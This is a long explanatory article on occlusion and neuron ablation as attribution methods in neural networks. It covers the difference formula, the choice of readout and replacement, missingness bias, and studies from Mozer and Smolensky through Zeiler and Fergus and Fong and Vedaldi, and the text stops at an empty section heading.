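# Occlusion and neuron ablation as measures of importance in neural networks

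## What does occlusion measure?

Occlusion tests which parts of an input a neural network's output depends on. A researcher hides one part, such as a patch of a photograph or a word in a sentence, runs the network again, and records how much the output changes. Ablation does the same inside the network. The researcher leaves the input unchanged and replaces the value of one internal unit with one that carries no information about that input. In both cases, the change in output is the importance score of the part that was hidden or replaced. These scores are attributions because they assign each part a share of the responsibility for an output.

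*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) connects the reasoning behind occlusion to the method of difference, which John Stuart Mill described in the 19th century. The method compares two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one and attributes any difference in the result to that circumstance. The paper counts 26 published methods that explain a model by removing features, and occlusion is among the simplest.

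### The parts of a network

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers through a fixed series of calculations. For an image classifier, the input is a grid of pixel values and the output is one score per class. The calculations are arranged in layers. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Training sets the weights, and neither occlusion nor ablation changes them.

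Many image networks have convolutional layers. Each channel in such a layer applies one small pattern of weights at every position in the image, producing a map of activations. Ablating the channel means overwriting the whole map.

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes each token as having its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each component takes the stream as input and adds its output back. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while MLP (feed-forward) layers work on one token at a time. The last step converts the stream into logits, one unbounded score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing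 by the sum of the exponentials.

A neuron is one of the hidden values inside an MLP layer. Each MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates, according to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025). An attention head is much larger than a neuron, since it contributes a full vector at every token.

### The difference formula

Let x be the input and f(x) a single number taken from the network's output. The single-unit effect of part i is

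f(x) − f(x with part i replaced).

In the lecture slides *Visualizing the processing in the input*, Fleuret presents this difference as a simple estimate of how important a region of an image is for a given output. The region is replaced with grey, and the rest of the image stays the same. A word can simply be deleted, which is how *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defines the occlusion value of a word in a sentence. To ablate a neuron, the researcher leaves the input x unchanged, runs the network up to that neuron, overwrites its activation, and computes every later layer using the new value.

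The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) separates methods that identify which inputs matter from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings through intervention. Occlusion belongs to the first field and ablation to the second, but both use the same arithmetic. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) used a single formula for words, hidden units and the individual numbers in a word's vector.

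The sign of an effect matters as well as its size. When f is a score for the right answer, a positive effect means that the part raised the score, and a negative effect means that it lowered it. For example, Li and colleagues' sentiment classifier did better on a very favourable film review, "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", when they erased "bonehead".

Anyone who applies the formula must choose what to remove, what to replace it with, and which number to use as f. The amount removed can change the result considerably. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of several sizes, and only the larger squares produced a map that concentrated on the main subject. In a transformer, one can remove a layer, a head or a neuron, which differ greatly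 in size. Zero is the usual first choice of replacement, though *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as arbitrary for an internal unit. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method relies on such assumptions, and that researchers should report them along with the scores.

### A linear example

Suppose the score is f = 3a + 2b − c, and a, b and c all equal 1, so the score is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. Setting a to zero lowers the score to 1, so the effect of a is 3. Setting b to zero lowers it to 2, so the effect of b is 2. Setting c to zero raises it to 5, so the effect of c is −1. The three effects add up to 4, the original score.

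The effects also add up for smaller groups. Removing a and c together lowers the score by 2, from 4 to 2, which is the sum of their separate effects. If the formula also contained a constant, say 10, the score would be 14 but the effects would not change. So all the effects together add up to the difference between the original score and the score with everything removed.

Occlusion effects add up only in functions without interactions, where each part makes its own contribution whatever the other parts are doing. Ancona and colleagues compared occlusion with four gradient-based methods and proved that all five give scores that add up for every group of features only if the model behaves linearly. For occlusion alone, it is enough that the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each part, which may be curved. Neural networks generally satisfy neither condition, so the effects of their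 units cannot be expected to sum to the output, and the joint effect of two units cannot be expected to equal the sum of their single-unit effects.

### Removal and the gradient

The gradient is the other common measure of how an output depends on a part. It is the rate at which the output changes for an infinitesimal change in the part, whereas removing the part is a finite and often large change. The two measures can rank the same parts in opposite orders, even when the function is linear.

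Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between gradients and removal effects with an investment example. An investor puts $100,000 in a fund that will multiply it by 1.05 over ten years and $1,000 in another that will multiply it by 10, for a final total of $115,000. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second fund. But removing the first investment would reduce the final total by $105,000, while removing the second would reduce it by only $10,000. The gradient is useful for deciding what to change, and the removal effects show how much of the $115,000 came from each investment.

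For a nonlinear function, the gradient can be zero even when removing an input changes the output. One example is a function that equals its input up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. At an input of 3, the gradient is zero because small changes to the input don't affect the output, yet setting the input to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. The same paper gives the exact relation between the two quantities. When the replacement value is zero, the removal effect equals the part's value multiplied by the average gradient as that part alone moves from zero to its actual value. In this example, the average gradient between 0 and 3 is one third, and multiplying it by 3 gives 1. The gradient at a single point therefore gives a good first-order estimate of the removal effect only where the slope changes little between zero and the actual value.

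### The choice of readout

The number f is the readout, and the same ablation can seem much more important under one readout than under another. For example, ablating a unit in a two-class classifier might lower the logit of the right class by 2 while the logit of the wrong class stays at 0. The table shows the effect for an input on which the classifier was nearly certain and for one on which it was undecided.

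| Readout | Nearly certain | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the right class | 6 → 4 | 0 → −2 |
| Probability of the right class | 0.998 → 0.982 | 0.500 → 0.119 |
| Loss | 0.002 → 0.018 | 0.693 → 2.127 |
| KL divergence from the original output | 0.011 | 0.434 |

The loss here is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability, which training is usually designed to reduce. The KL divergence compares the probabilities of all classes before and after ablation. It is the sum, over all classes, of the original probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the original probability to the new one. It is zero when the ablation leaves the probabilities unchanged.

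The unit has the same effect on the logit for both inputs, but it accounts for less than 2 percentage points of probability on one and 38 on the other. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), adding 2 to a logit can similarly raise the probability by anywhere from 1 to 40 percentage points, depending on the starting point.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. Since the components of a transformer add their results to the residual stream, a component can easily shift this difference by a fixed amount, but shifting a probability by a fixed amount is much harder. Subtracting also cancels anything that raises both logits equally. A single logit can rise without any change in the probabilities, because adding 1 to every logit leaves them the same. The logit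 difference can change because the right answer's logit moved or because the wrong one's did, so they advise checking the two separately.

KL divergence covers the entire output but loses the sign of the change. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that a change in logit difference can be positive or negative, while KL divergence is never negative. An ablation that improves the answer can therefore have the same KL divergence as one that damages it.

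The choice between logit difference and probability as the measure of an effect can change which components appear important. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested the attention heads of the language model GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They ran the model on a version with one name changed, copied in the activation of a single head from the original run, and flagged the head if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. Earlier work had identified two heads that push against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda flagged both when they measured effects by logit difference, but only one when they used probability. A likely reason is that a probability already close to zero has little room to fall.

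### One input or many

The formula gives an effect on one input. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) lists among the drawbacks of occlusion that a map for one photograph may not hold for any other. To make a general statement about a unit, a researcher has to average its effects over a dataset, which loses information. For example, a neuron that raises the right logit by 2 on half the inputs and lowers it by 2 on the other half has an average effect of zero.

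Rare effects are almost as easy to miss. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) measures perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Masking ten randomly chosen neurons in the MLP layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, raised its perplexity from 18.16 to 18.18 on average, an extra loss of about 0.0012 per token. That increase could come from every token becoming very slightly harder to predict, or from one token in 800 gaining a full unit of loss.

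Averaged effects can also be mistaken for a measure of how useful a feature is for the task. Measuring usefulness requires training a new model without the feature, which is called LOCO (leave one covariate out). According to *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024), LOCO gives information about the learning algorithm, while occlusion gives information about one particular trained model. Li and colleagues trained networks on GloVe vectors, which are pre-made lists of 50 numbers that represent words, and found that the 31st number dominated the importance scores on almost every task. When they removed it and retrained, the 26th became dominant. When they removed both and retrained again, performance did not drop, so the tasks did not require the 31st number even though the original networks relied heavily on it.

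### Necessity and sufficiency

If removing a part makes the output worse, that is evidence that the part was necessary, at least on those inputs and with the rest of the network in place. Sufficiency is a different property, the ability to preserve the output when the other parts are gone. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) defines both for a set of attention heads. The set is necessary if ablating it alone lowers performance, and sufficient if the model keeps its performance when all the other heads are ablated. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, tests sufficiency by zeroing every component outside the proposed mechanism.

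Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with logic gates. If an output requires both A and B, removing either one destroys it, so both are necessary and neither is sufficient. If either A or B alone is enough to produce the output, each is sufficient and neither is necessary.

A sufficient part may also be only a small piece of the mechanism. In one toy example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then turns the combination into a high logit for "Prize". If an experimenter runs this model on random words and restores only the neuron's activation from the original run, the model predicts "Prize" again. The head was just as necessary, but the restored activation already included its effect.

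Keeping a set of components while ablating all the others is a stricter test. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a search for the smallest set that still reproduced a language model's prediction found sets with a median size of eight, out of 46,080 components. Keeping eight random components reproduced none of 115 predictions. Keeping the eight with the largest individual contributions reproduced only 7 percent, because a component can fail when the components that supply its inputs are ablated. For some predictions, the search collected hundreds of components and still did not recover the token.

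## Where did the method come from, and what did Zeiler and Fergus show?

### Removing units in 1988

Researchers removed neurons from networks well before they covered patches of photographs. In 1988, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, wanted to measure how much each neuron contributes to a trained network, both to understand the network and to trim it. They listed several reasons why a neuron with large outgoing weights can have little effect, which makes those weights an unreliable measure. The neuron's contributions may cancel out in the next layer. The neurons that receive its signal may already be so strongly on or off that more input barely changes them, or they may have only weak outgoing connections. A neuron may also have nearly the same activation on every input, in which case a constant could replace it.

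They therefore defined the relevance of a unit by removing it:

relevance of unit i = error without unit i − error with unit i.

The error covers the whole training set, and a positive relevance means that the unit was reducing it. Relevance is the difference formula from the previous section, with the negative of the error as the readout. To make removal precise, they multiplied each unit's output by an imaginary gate. The gate is normally 1, and setting it to 0 removes the unit, which researchers now call zero ablation. They could also use a derivative with respect to the gate to estimate relevance without a separate pass through the data for every unit.

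In one experiment, they trained small networks with four inputs, whose correlations with the correct output were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The network needed only the first input, A, but the average weights from the first three inputs to the hidden unit were 3.15, 1.23 and 0.83, roughly following the correlations. Removing A raised the error by 5.36, while removing any other input hardly changed it, so the relevance scores showed which input the network needed more clearly than the weights did.

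Mozer and Smolensky then used relevance to trim trained networks, repeatedly removing the unit with the lowest estimated relevance and retraining. One task was to sort drawings of trains into eastbound and westbound using seven features, where either of two pairs of features was enough. Trimming the inputs from seven to two left one of those pairs in all 100 runs. Random trimming would do so 9.5 percent of the time, since there are 21 possible pairs. A discarded feature wasn't necessarily useless, because each run also discarded the other pair that would have been enough.

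They also found it "somewhat surprising" how easily a network recovered from the loss of a unit. People usually expected a network with spare hidden units to use all of them to memorise its training data. In their simulations, removing a hidden unit often left performance above the required standard even without further training. In such cases the unit had low relevance, either because it had been doing very little or because the remaining units could also support the output.

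### The grey square

Zeiler and Fergus brought removal to large image classifiers in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, which they circulated in 2013 and presented at ECCV, a computer vision conference, in 2014. Their network had five convolutional layers, two more layers of 4,096 neurons each, and a softmax output. They trained it on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes.

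Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether the classifier was using the object in a photograph or its surroundings. Accuracy alone cannot show which, because if boats usually appear on water, a network can label many boats correctly by detecting water.

To separate the two, they covered part of a photograph with a grey square, ran the network, moved the square, and ran the network again, until they had tested the whole image. At each position they recorded:

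- the probability of the correct class;
- the most probable label;
- the total activity of one channel in layer 5, the last convolutional layer, which they chose because it responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

Plotting each result at the position of the square produces three maps. The probability map is low where covering the image made the correct class less likely. The label map shows which class the network predicted at each position. The channel map plots the activation of one internal channel and shows which parts of the image stimulate it.

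One photograph shows a Pomeranian dog with a tennis ball. Covering the dog's face greatly reduced the probability of "Pomeranian". When the square hid the face but not the ball, the most probable label became "tennis ball". The strongest channel also responded to the face, so the channel map and the probability map agreed in this example.

In the other two examples, the strongest channel and the classifier's output depended on different parts of the image. In a photograph labelled "car wheel", the strongest channel responded to text on the car, but the probability of the correct class was most sensitive to the wheel. In a photograph of an Afghan hound among people, the strongest channel responded to faces, while the classification depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus explain that the classifier uses many channels, so its output need not follow the most active one.

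A unit's activation on an input is therefore a poor guide to its importance for a particular output. If hiding the text deactivates the strongest channel but leaves "car wheel" just as likely, that prediction did not depend on the channel being active. Covering the Pomeranian's face lowered both the channel's activity and the class probability, but this is weaker evidence that the channel contributed to the prediction, because covering the face also changed the input to many other channels. Measuring the strongest channel's contribution would require ablating it while leaving the photograph uncovered.

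Much of the paper is about a technique that projects a channel's activity back to the pixels to display the pattern that stimulates it. Zeiler and Fergus also used the channel maps to check these pictures. Covering the displayed pattern sharply reduced the channel's activity, which is evidence that the pictures were accurate.

Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the classifier was sensitive to local structure and was not just using the broad scene. Bau describes this as very surprising at the time, because it was far from clear that a "dog" classifier would depend on a small portion of an image. The three examples show that a network trained only on whole-image labels can depend on the labelled object, but not how often it does so across 1,000 classes. Photographs also don't normally contain grey squares, so some of the drop in probability may come from the square itself.

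### Patch size and stride

An occlusion map depends on the size of the patch and on the stride, which is the distance the patch moves between runs. Zeiler and Fergus do not give either number for their maps. For a square image of width W, a patch of width k and a stride of s, the number of positions along each side is

(W − k)/s + 1,

rounded down if necessary. With a 224-pixel image and a 32-pixel patch, a stride of 16 gives 13 positions per side, or 169 runs of the network. A stride of 8 requires 625 runs, and a stride of 1 requires 37,249.

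A smaller stride adds detail to the map, but the patch size limits how much. If the output depends on a single pixel, every 32-pixel patch that covers it causes the same drop, so the map shows a block 32 pixels wide, even with a stride of 1. A stride larger than the patch leaves strips of the image that no patch covers.

Smaller patches can locate evidence more precisely, but they can miss evidence that appears twice in the image. For example, a classifier might give "dog" the same score as long as at least one eye is visible. Covering either eye alone would not change the score, so both eyes would look unimportant on the map. A patch large enough to hide both would cause a large drop. This may be why only the larger squares produced a map concentrated on the main subject in the experiment by Ancona and colleagues described earlier. But a large patch also hides whatever lies next to the important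 part, and a single score cannot separate their effects. There is better evidence that a region matters if it stands out at several patch sizes than if only one size was tried.

### Removing whole layers

In the same paper, Zeiler and Fergus removed entire layers from their own copy of AlexNet, an earlier network with a similar design. They measured top-5 error, the percentage of images for which the correct class is not among the network's five most probable labels.

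| Layers removed | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| None | 18.1% |
| 7 | 18.4% |
| 3 and 4 | 22.1% |
| 6 and 7 | 22.4% |
| 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 50.1% |

Layers 6 and 7 hold most of the network's weights, so Zeiler and Fergus were surprised that removing them raised the error by only 4.3 percentage points. Removing layers 3 and 4 raised it by 4.0 points. Removing all four layers raised it by 32.0 points. The two separate effects add up to only 8.3 points, so the interaction between them is 23.7 points. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that a minimum depth was more important than any individual section of the network.

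Zeiler and Fergus called their layer-removal experiment an ablation study, but they trained each smaller network from scratch, so the remaining layers could learn to do without the missing ones. LOCO similarly retrains a model after removing an input feature.

Retraining can greatly change the measured effect of removing a layer. In the trained network, the output layer calculates its scores from the activations of layer 7. Setting all of those activations to zero without retraining would leave only the output layer's constants, so every photograph would get the same five top labels. With 1,000 equally common classes, the top-5 error would be 99.5 percent. After retraining without layer 7, it was 18.4 percent. The trained network therefore depends completely on layer 7, even though a network can learn the task almost as well without it.

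Retraining also adds some randomness, because networks with the same design end up with different weights when they start from different random values. The 0.3-point gap for layer 7 is small enough that it could come from that variation.

Mozer and Smolensky's trimming procedure used both operations. They defined a unit's relevance for the current network and retrained the network only after removing a unit.

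### Words and hidden units

In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko had already used removal to explain individual predictions. They assigned a contribution to each feature value based on how the prediction changed when the model lacked that value. Their method could be applied to any classifier, not just neural networks or models that take images.

Li and colleagues applied the idea to language in 2016. They divided the change in the log-likelihood of the correct label by its original value, then averaged the result over examples. This readout gives more weight to inputs on which the model was nearly certain. In the two-class example from the previous section, lowering the correct label's logit by 2 would give a score of about 6.3 on the nearly certain input and 2.1 on the undecided one, using unrounded losses. The change in probability, by contrast, is larger on the undecided input.

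Li and colleagues compared three sentiment classifiers: a simple recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time, an LSTM, which adds gates that control what the network retains, and an LSTM that reads in both directions. Their accuracies on whole sentences were 45.3, 50.1 and 52.6 percent, in that order. Erasing the word "masterpiece" gave importance scores of 3.3, 32 and 104. Li and colleagues suggest that the gates help the LSTMs focus on words that indicate sentiment. Part of the gap could also come from the formula, since a model that is already more confident gets a higher score for the same change in its logits.

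Words with negative scores, like "bonehead" in the earlier example, pointed to a common mistake. The classifier also did better without "skip" in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", apparently because it had assigned the word its usual sentiment.

They also erased individual hidden units in networks that label words with their part of speech. A few numbers in the input vectors had high importance scores, while scores in the later layers were lower and more even. They concluded that the final decision was more robust to a change in any one of these later units. The layer as a whole could still be important, since many units with small separate effects can have a large joint effect. Training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, also spread importance more evenly across the input numbers.

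Some decisions depend on whole phrases, so Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal would change a classifier's answer. The hotel reviews averaged 120 words, and a review of that length has 2^120 possible subsets, too many to test, so they trained a second model to choose which words to erase. They rewarded it only if the label changed, and gave a larger reward for erasing fewer words. They also penalized frequent switching between keeping and erasing, which encouraged the removal of whole phrases. The sets it found were not guaranteed to be the smallest.

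### Learning the shape of the patch

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, applied a similar search to images. They replaced the sliding square with a mask that can take any shape. Each pixel has a mask value m between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the pixel unchanged and lower values remove more of it, usually by blurring. They then looked for the mask that minimises

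λ × (sum of 1 − m over all pixels) + (class score of the masked image).

The first term penalises removing pixels, and the second is low when the removal has destroyed the evidence for the class. A higher λ favours a smaller region. They call this the deletion game, and it finds a region that the prediction needs. In the preservation game, the mask instead keeps as little of the image as possible while leaving the class score high, which finds a region that is enough to support the prediction.

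Fong and Vedaldi found these masks by gradient descent, adjusting all the mask values together over 300 steps. This tests regions jointly, which a single sliding square cannot do. But the search can also exploit weaknesses in the network. In a photograph of a cup, the mask added structured swirls along the rim. In another, it left a pole in place and put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky. Both changes lowered the score without removing the object. To discourage such solutions, they used a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values, penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring values, and shifted the image slightly at random during the search.

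The resulting masks suggested that the network sometimes relies more on context than on the labelled object. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask highlighted a spoon, and hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar of sauce. This may be because the training photographs for this class contain more spoons than jars, which appeared to be true of those examined. For a truck, another attribution method had highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring a box over the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

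Fong and Vedaldi also noticed that animals' faces seemed to matter more than their feet. To test this, they measured the masks around the eyes and feet in 3,558 images of 76 kinds of animal. For all 76 kinds, the eyes were more important on average. Measurements like this can support a general claim about a classifier's behaviour, which a few selected examples cannot.

The learned masks did not beat simple occlusion on every test. One test drew a box around the highlighted area and compared it with a human-drawn box around the main object. The learned masks failed on 43.1 to 44.0 percent of images, depending on how the authors converted maps into boxes, and occlusion failed on 48.6 to 51.2 percent. Another test, the pointing game, checks whether the highest point of a map falls on the object:

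| Method | Points on the object |
|---|---|
| Always the centre of the image | 27.9% |
| Gradient | 36.4% |
| Learned mask | 37.5% |
| Blurred circles of varying size | 42.3% |
| Standard occlusion | 44.5% |
| Blurred circles of one size | 45.4% |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 51.0% |

The best method in the table sends a class-specific signal backwards through the network. Occlusion did well for such a simple procedure, and letting the patch size vary did not improve the result. Neither test directly measures what the classifier used. For example, a map that correctly marked the spoon as evidence for "chocolate sauce" could count as a failure, because the spoon is not the labelled object.

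The deletion game also depends on λ, which sets the trade-off between a small mask and a low score. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) removes this trade-off by fixing the mask's area in advance. The method searches for the mask of that size with the highest class score, and then for the smallest area at which the score reaches a chosen level.

### Three choices behind 26 methods

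In 2020, Covert and colleagues organised 26 of these methods by three choices: how each method removes features, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises the results. They classified occlusion as a method that replaces features with zeros, measures a prediction, and removes one part at a time.

Several other methods differ from occlusion in only one of these choices. CXPlain measures the loss instead of the prediction. PredDiff fills the gap with likely values estimated from the surrounding pixels. RISE hides many random areas at once and averages the results. If two methods disagree about an image, a researcher can change one choice at a time to find out which choice causes the disagreement. Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by recombining the existing choices.

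Their list concerns input features, but the same choices can describe the removal of units and layers:

| Experiment | How the part is removed | Readout | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozer and Smolensky, units | Output set to zero | Training error | One unit at a time |
| Zeiler and Fergus, patches | Grey fill | Class probability, label or channel activity | One patch at a time |
| Zeiler and Fergus, layers | New network trained without them | Top-5 error | Selected groups of layers |
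| Li and colleagues, words | Word erased | Log-likelihood or predicted label | One word at a time, or a small set that changes the label |
| Fong and Vedaldi, image regions | Usually blurred | Class probability | Small region that lowers the score |

### Occlusion today

Occlusion still has the practical advantage of needing only a model's inputs and outputs, not its gradients or internal activations. Its main drawbacks are that each image requires hundreds of runs and that the choice of patch is arbitrary. The pointing results above come from older image classifiers, so they don't establish how well occlusion maps would perform on current models that process both images and text.

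For these newer models, researchers also use removal to check maps made by other methods. In a deletion test, they remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how far the model's score falls. In an insertion test, they add those pixels to a blank image and measure how far it rises. *Saliency-R1* (2026) applies both tests to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers in text about images, using 1,000 images from each of three datasets. Its new method did as well as or better than six alternatives based on gradients, activations or attention, but the comparison did not include occlusion maps. *There is More to Attention* (2025) uses a removal test on 5,000 ImageNet photographs to evaluate explanations of vision transformers, and separately compares the maps with records of where people look.

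An occlusion map would have an advantage in a deletion test, especially if both filled hidden regions the same way, because the map already ranks regions by how far the score falls when each is hidden. It could still do badly if the image contained redundant evidence, because the test removes many regions together while the map scores each one separately.

These tests also depend on many of the same choices as occlusion. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, notes that the results change with the size of the removed pieces, what replaces them, and whether the test scores the predicted class or the true one. The choice of class matters most when the model is wrong. If a region of a scan supports an incorrect diagnosis, removing it lowers the score of the predicted class and may raise the score of the true one. The region would then count as important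 evidence under one version of the test and as a harmful distraction under the other.

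## What should stand in for the removed part?

A trained network needs a value for every input and every neuron, so removing one means replacing its value with another. A classifier for colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, always takes 150,528 numbers, so removing a patch means overwriting its pixels with other numbers. A removed neuron also needs a replacement activation, because the next layer still multiplies that activation by a weight. The measured effect of any removal is therefore relative to the replacement used.

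The choice of replacement can change both the size and the sign of a part's measured effect. In the linear example from the first section, f = 3a + 2b − c, replacing a with a value r lowers the score by 3(a − r). If a is 1, its effect is 3 when r is 0, zero when r is 1, and −3 when r is 2, even though the function and the input are the same in all three cases.

### Filling a hole in a photograph

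The simplest fill is a single colour, such as Zeiler and Fergus's grey or plain black. Many image pipelines subtract the average colour from every pixel before running the network, so filling with zero after that step is often the same as filling with grey. A single colour removes little wherever the photograph already has that colour. A black square on a black cat's back leaves the pixels almost unchanged, so the back gets a score near zero even if the classifier depends on dark fur.

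Blurring avoids hard edges but leaves some of the evidence in place. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blurred entire ImageNet photographs and could still roughly make out the contents. If blurring part of an image has little effect, the coarse shapes and colours that remain may therefore have been enough for the classifier.

A generative model can also fill in the removed part. *GANMEX* (2020) generates a version of the image that belongs to another chosen class and takes its replacement values from that version, so the effect reflects what distinguishes the two classes. Generated fills look more natural than grey squares, but the result depends on a second model. If the generator replaces a dog's face with another dog's face, the score for "dog" hardly changes, and the face looks unimportant.

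### Averaging over plausible values

Instead of choosing one fill, a researcher can try many and average the predictions. In their 2008 work on removing features, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko considered three ways to make a feature unknown. One could mark it as missing, which few classifiers allow, retrain the classifier without it, or average over the values it might have had. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, developed the third option for images as prediction difference analysis, the method that the previous section called PredDiff. The probability of class c without part i is

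p(c | x without i) = Σ p(v | rest of x) × p(c | x with part i set to v),

where the sum runs over all values v that the part could take. Likely values get more weight than unlikely ones. The importance score, called the weight of evidence, is

log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without i), where odds = p/(1 − p).

For example, a fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the odds from 9:1 to 1:1 and gives a score of 3.17. A fall from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces the odds from 99:1 to 9:1 and gives a slightly higher score, 3.46.

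No one knows the true distribution of a missing patch, so Zintgraf and colleagues tried two approximations. Marginal sampling copies patches from the same position in other photographs. Conditional sampling draws a patch that fits its surroundings, using a normal distribution fitted to small pieces of images. They typically filled a patch of 10 by 10 pixels based on the surrounding pixels in a 14 by 14 window. Ten samples per position were enough, but the analysis still took 20 to 70 minutes per image on average, depending on the network.

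In their example maps, conditional sampling concentrated importance more closely on the object, while marginal sampling gave high scores to saxophone pixels that were predictable from their neighbours. To score highly under conditional sampling, a patch must both matter for the class and be hard to predict from its surroundings. This helps find distinctive evidence, but it can hide pixels that the classifier uses. A smooth stretch of brass may contribute a lot to the "saxophone" prediction and still get a low score, because each sampled replacement is another smooth stretch of brass.

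Covert and colleagues argue that averaging over the conditional distribution is the only way of removing features that agrees with the axioms of probability. If the classifier's outputs were the true class probabilities, the sum above would equal the probability of the class given the remaining features. But the classifier's probabilities can be wrong, and a normal distribution over small patches is a rough model of photographs.

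### When the patch itself changes the answer

An image with a black square in it is off-distribution, meaning unlike the images the network was trained on. If the score falls when the square is added, the cause may be the loss of the evidence it covers, or it may be the square itself. Most fills have this problem, and there is good evidence that the fill itself can have a large effect on the score.

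Jain and colleagues blacked out 16-by-16 patches in ImageNet photographs and ran the images through ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. As more patches went black, the predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the image gone, the changed predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. The label often changed even when they removed the least conspicuous regions first. Filling the patches with the average colour, random colours or random noise gave similar results. Blurring them reduced the problem, which the researchers call missingness bias, but did not eliminate it.

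They compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, which turns each 16-by-16 patch into a token. A transformer accepts any number of tokens, so they could drop the tokens of a hidden region without replacing them. The transformer kept its original prediction much longer, and when the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. For a photograph of a flatworm, it gave "flatworm" or "sea slug" where ResNet-50 gave "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports the same contrast.

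Dropping a token still does more than remove its information. An attention head's weights over the tokens add up to 1, so the remaining tokens take over the missing token's share. Some of the reduction in bias comes from the transformer itself. When Jain and colleagues blacked out image patches instead of dropping them, the transformer still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, though more than with dropped tokens.

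The bias also affects the explanations. LIME hides many random combinations of regions, fits a linear model to the resulting scores, and uses its weights as measures of importance. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions under different colours agreed little more than randomly chosen regions would. In a deletion test on the same model, removing random regions changed its predictions about as quickly as removing LIME's top-ranked regions. Learned masks like those Fong and Vedaldi introduced did no better.

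These experiments hid many small patches at once, and the bias was weaker for very large patches. An occlusion map hides one patch at a time, using the same square at every position. If the square itself lowers the model's score by about the same amount everywhere, the differences between positions can still be informative even when the size of each drop is not. That assumption fails where the square creates a new shape, such as a hard edge across a smooth sky.

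### Removing words

A sentence can be any length, so words can be deleted without a replacement. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways of removing words in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, two transformer models, on two tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Then they removed a randomly chosen 20, 50 or 80 percent of tokens by each method and measured accuracy. Because every method removed the same tokens, they attributed differences in accuracy to the replacement.

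Blocking attention to the removed tokens and replacing them with the mask token, which appeared in both models' original training, preserved accuracy best. Replacing a token's vector with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token, and deleting tokens lowered it by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention. Averaging over words proposed by a language model, the textual counterpart of prediction difference analysis, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

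Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how familiar the altered text is to the model, but the last result shows a weakness in that proxy. Accuracy can fall because the input is strange or because a natural replacement carries contrary evidence. For example, a language model might replace "superb" with "dull". The new sentence is ordinary, but its sentiment has changed, so a classifier that labels it correctly is marked wrong against the original label.

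They also explain more clearly why strange inputs matter. For a single trained network, they point out, the cause of the drop is certain, because the researcher replaced some features and the output changed. The problem is that people expect the score to reflect what the network learned from its data. Suppose someone trains a classifier on single words and then explains each prediction by replacing the word with the mask marker. Each score compares the output for the word with the output for the marker alone, which the training data never determined. Two copies of the classifier might give the marker a 0.3 and a 0.8 probability of being positive, just because they started from different random weights. If both give "superb" 0.95, its importance is 0.65 in one and 0.15 in the other, although the two have learned the same thing about the word.

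### Occlusions that improve the answer

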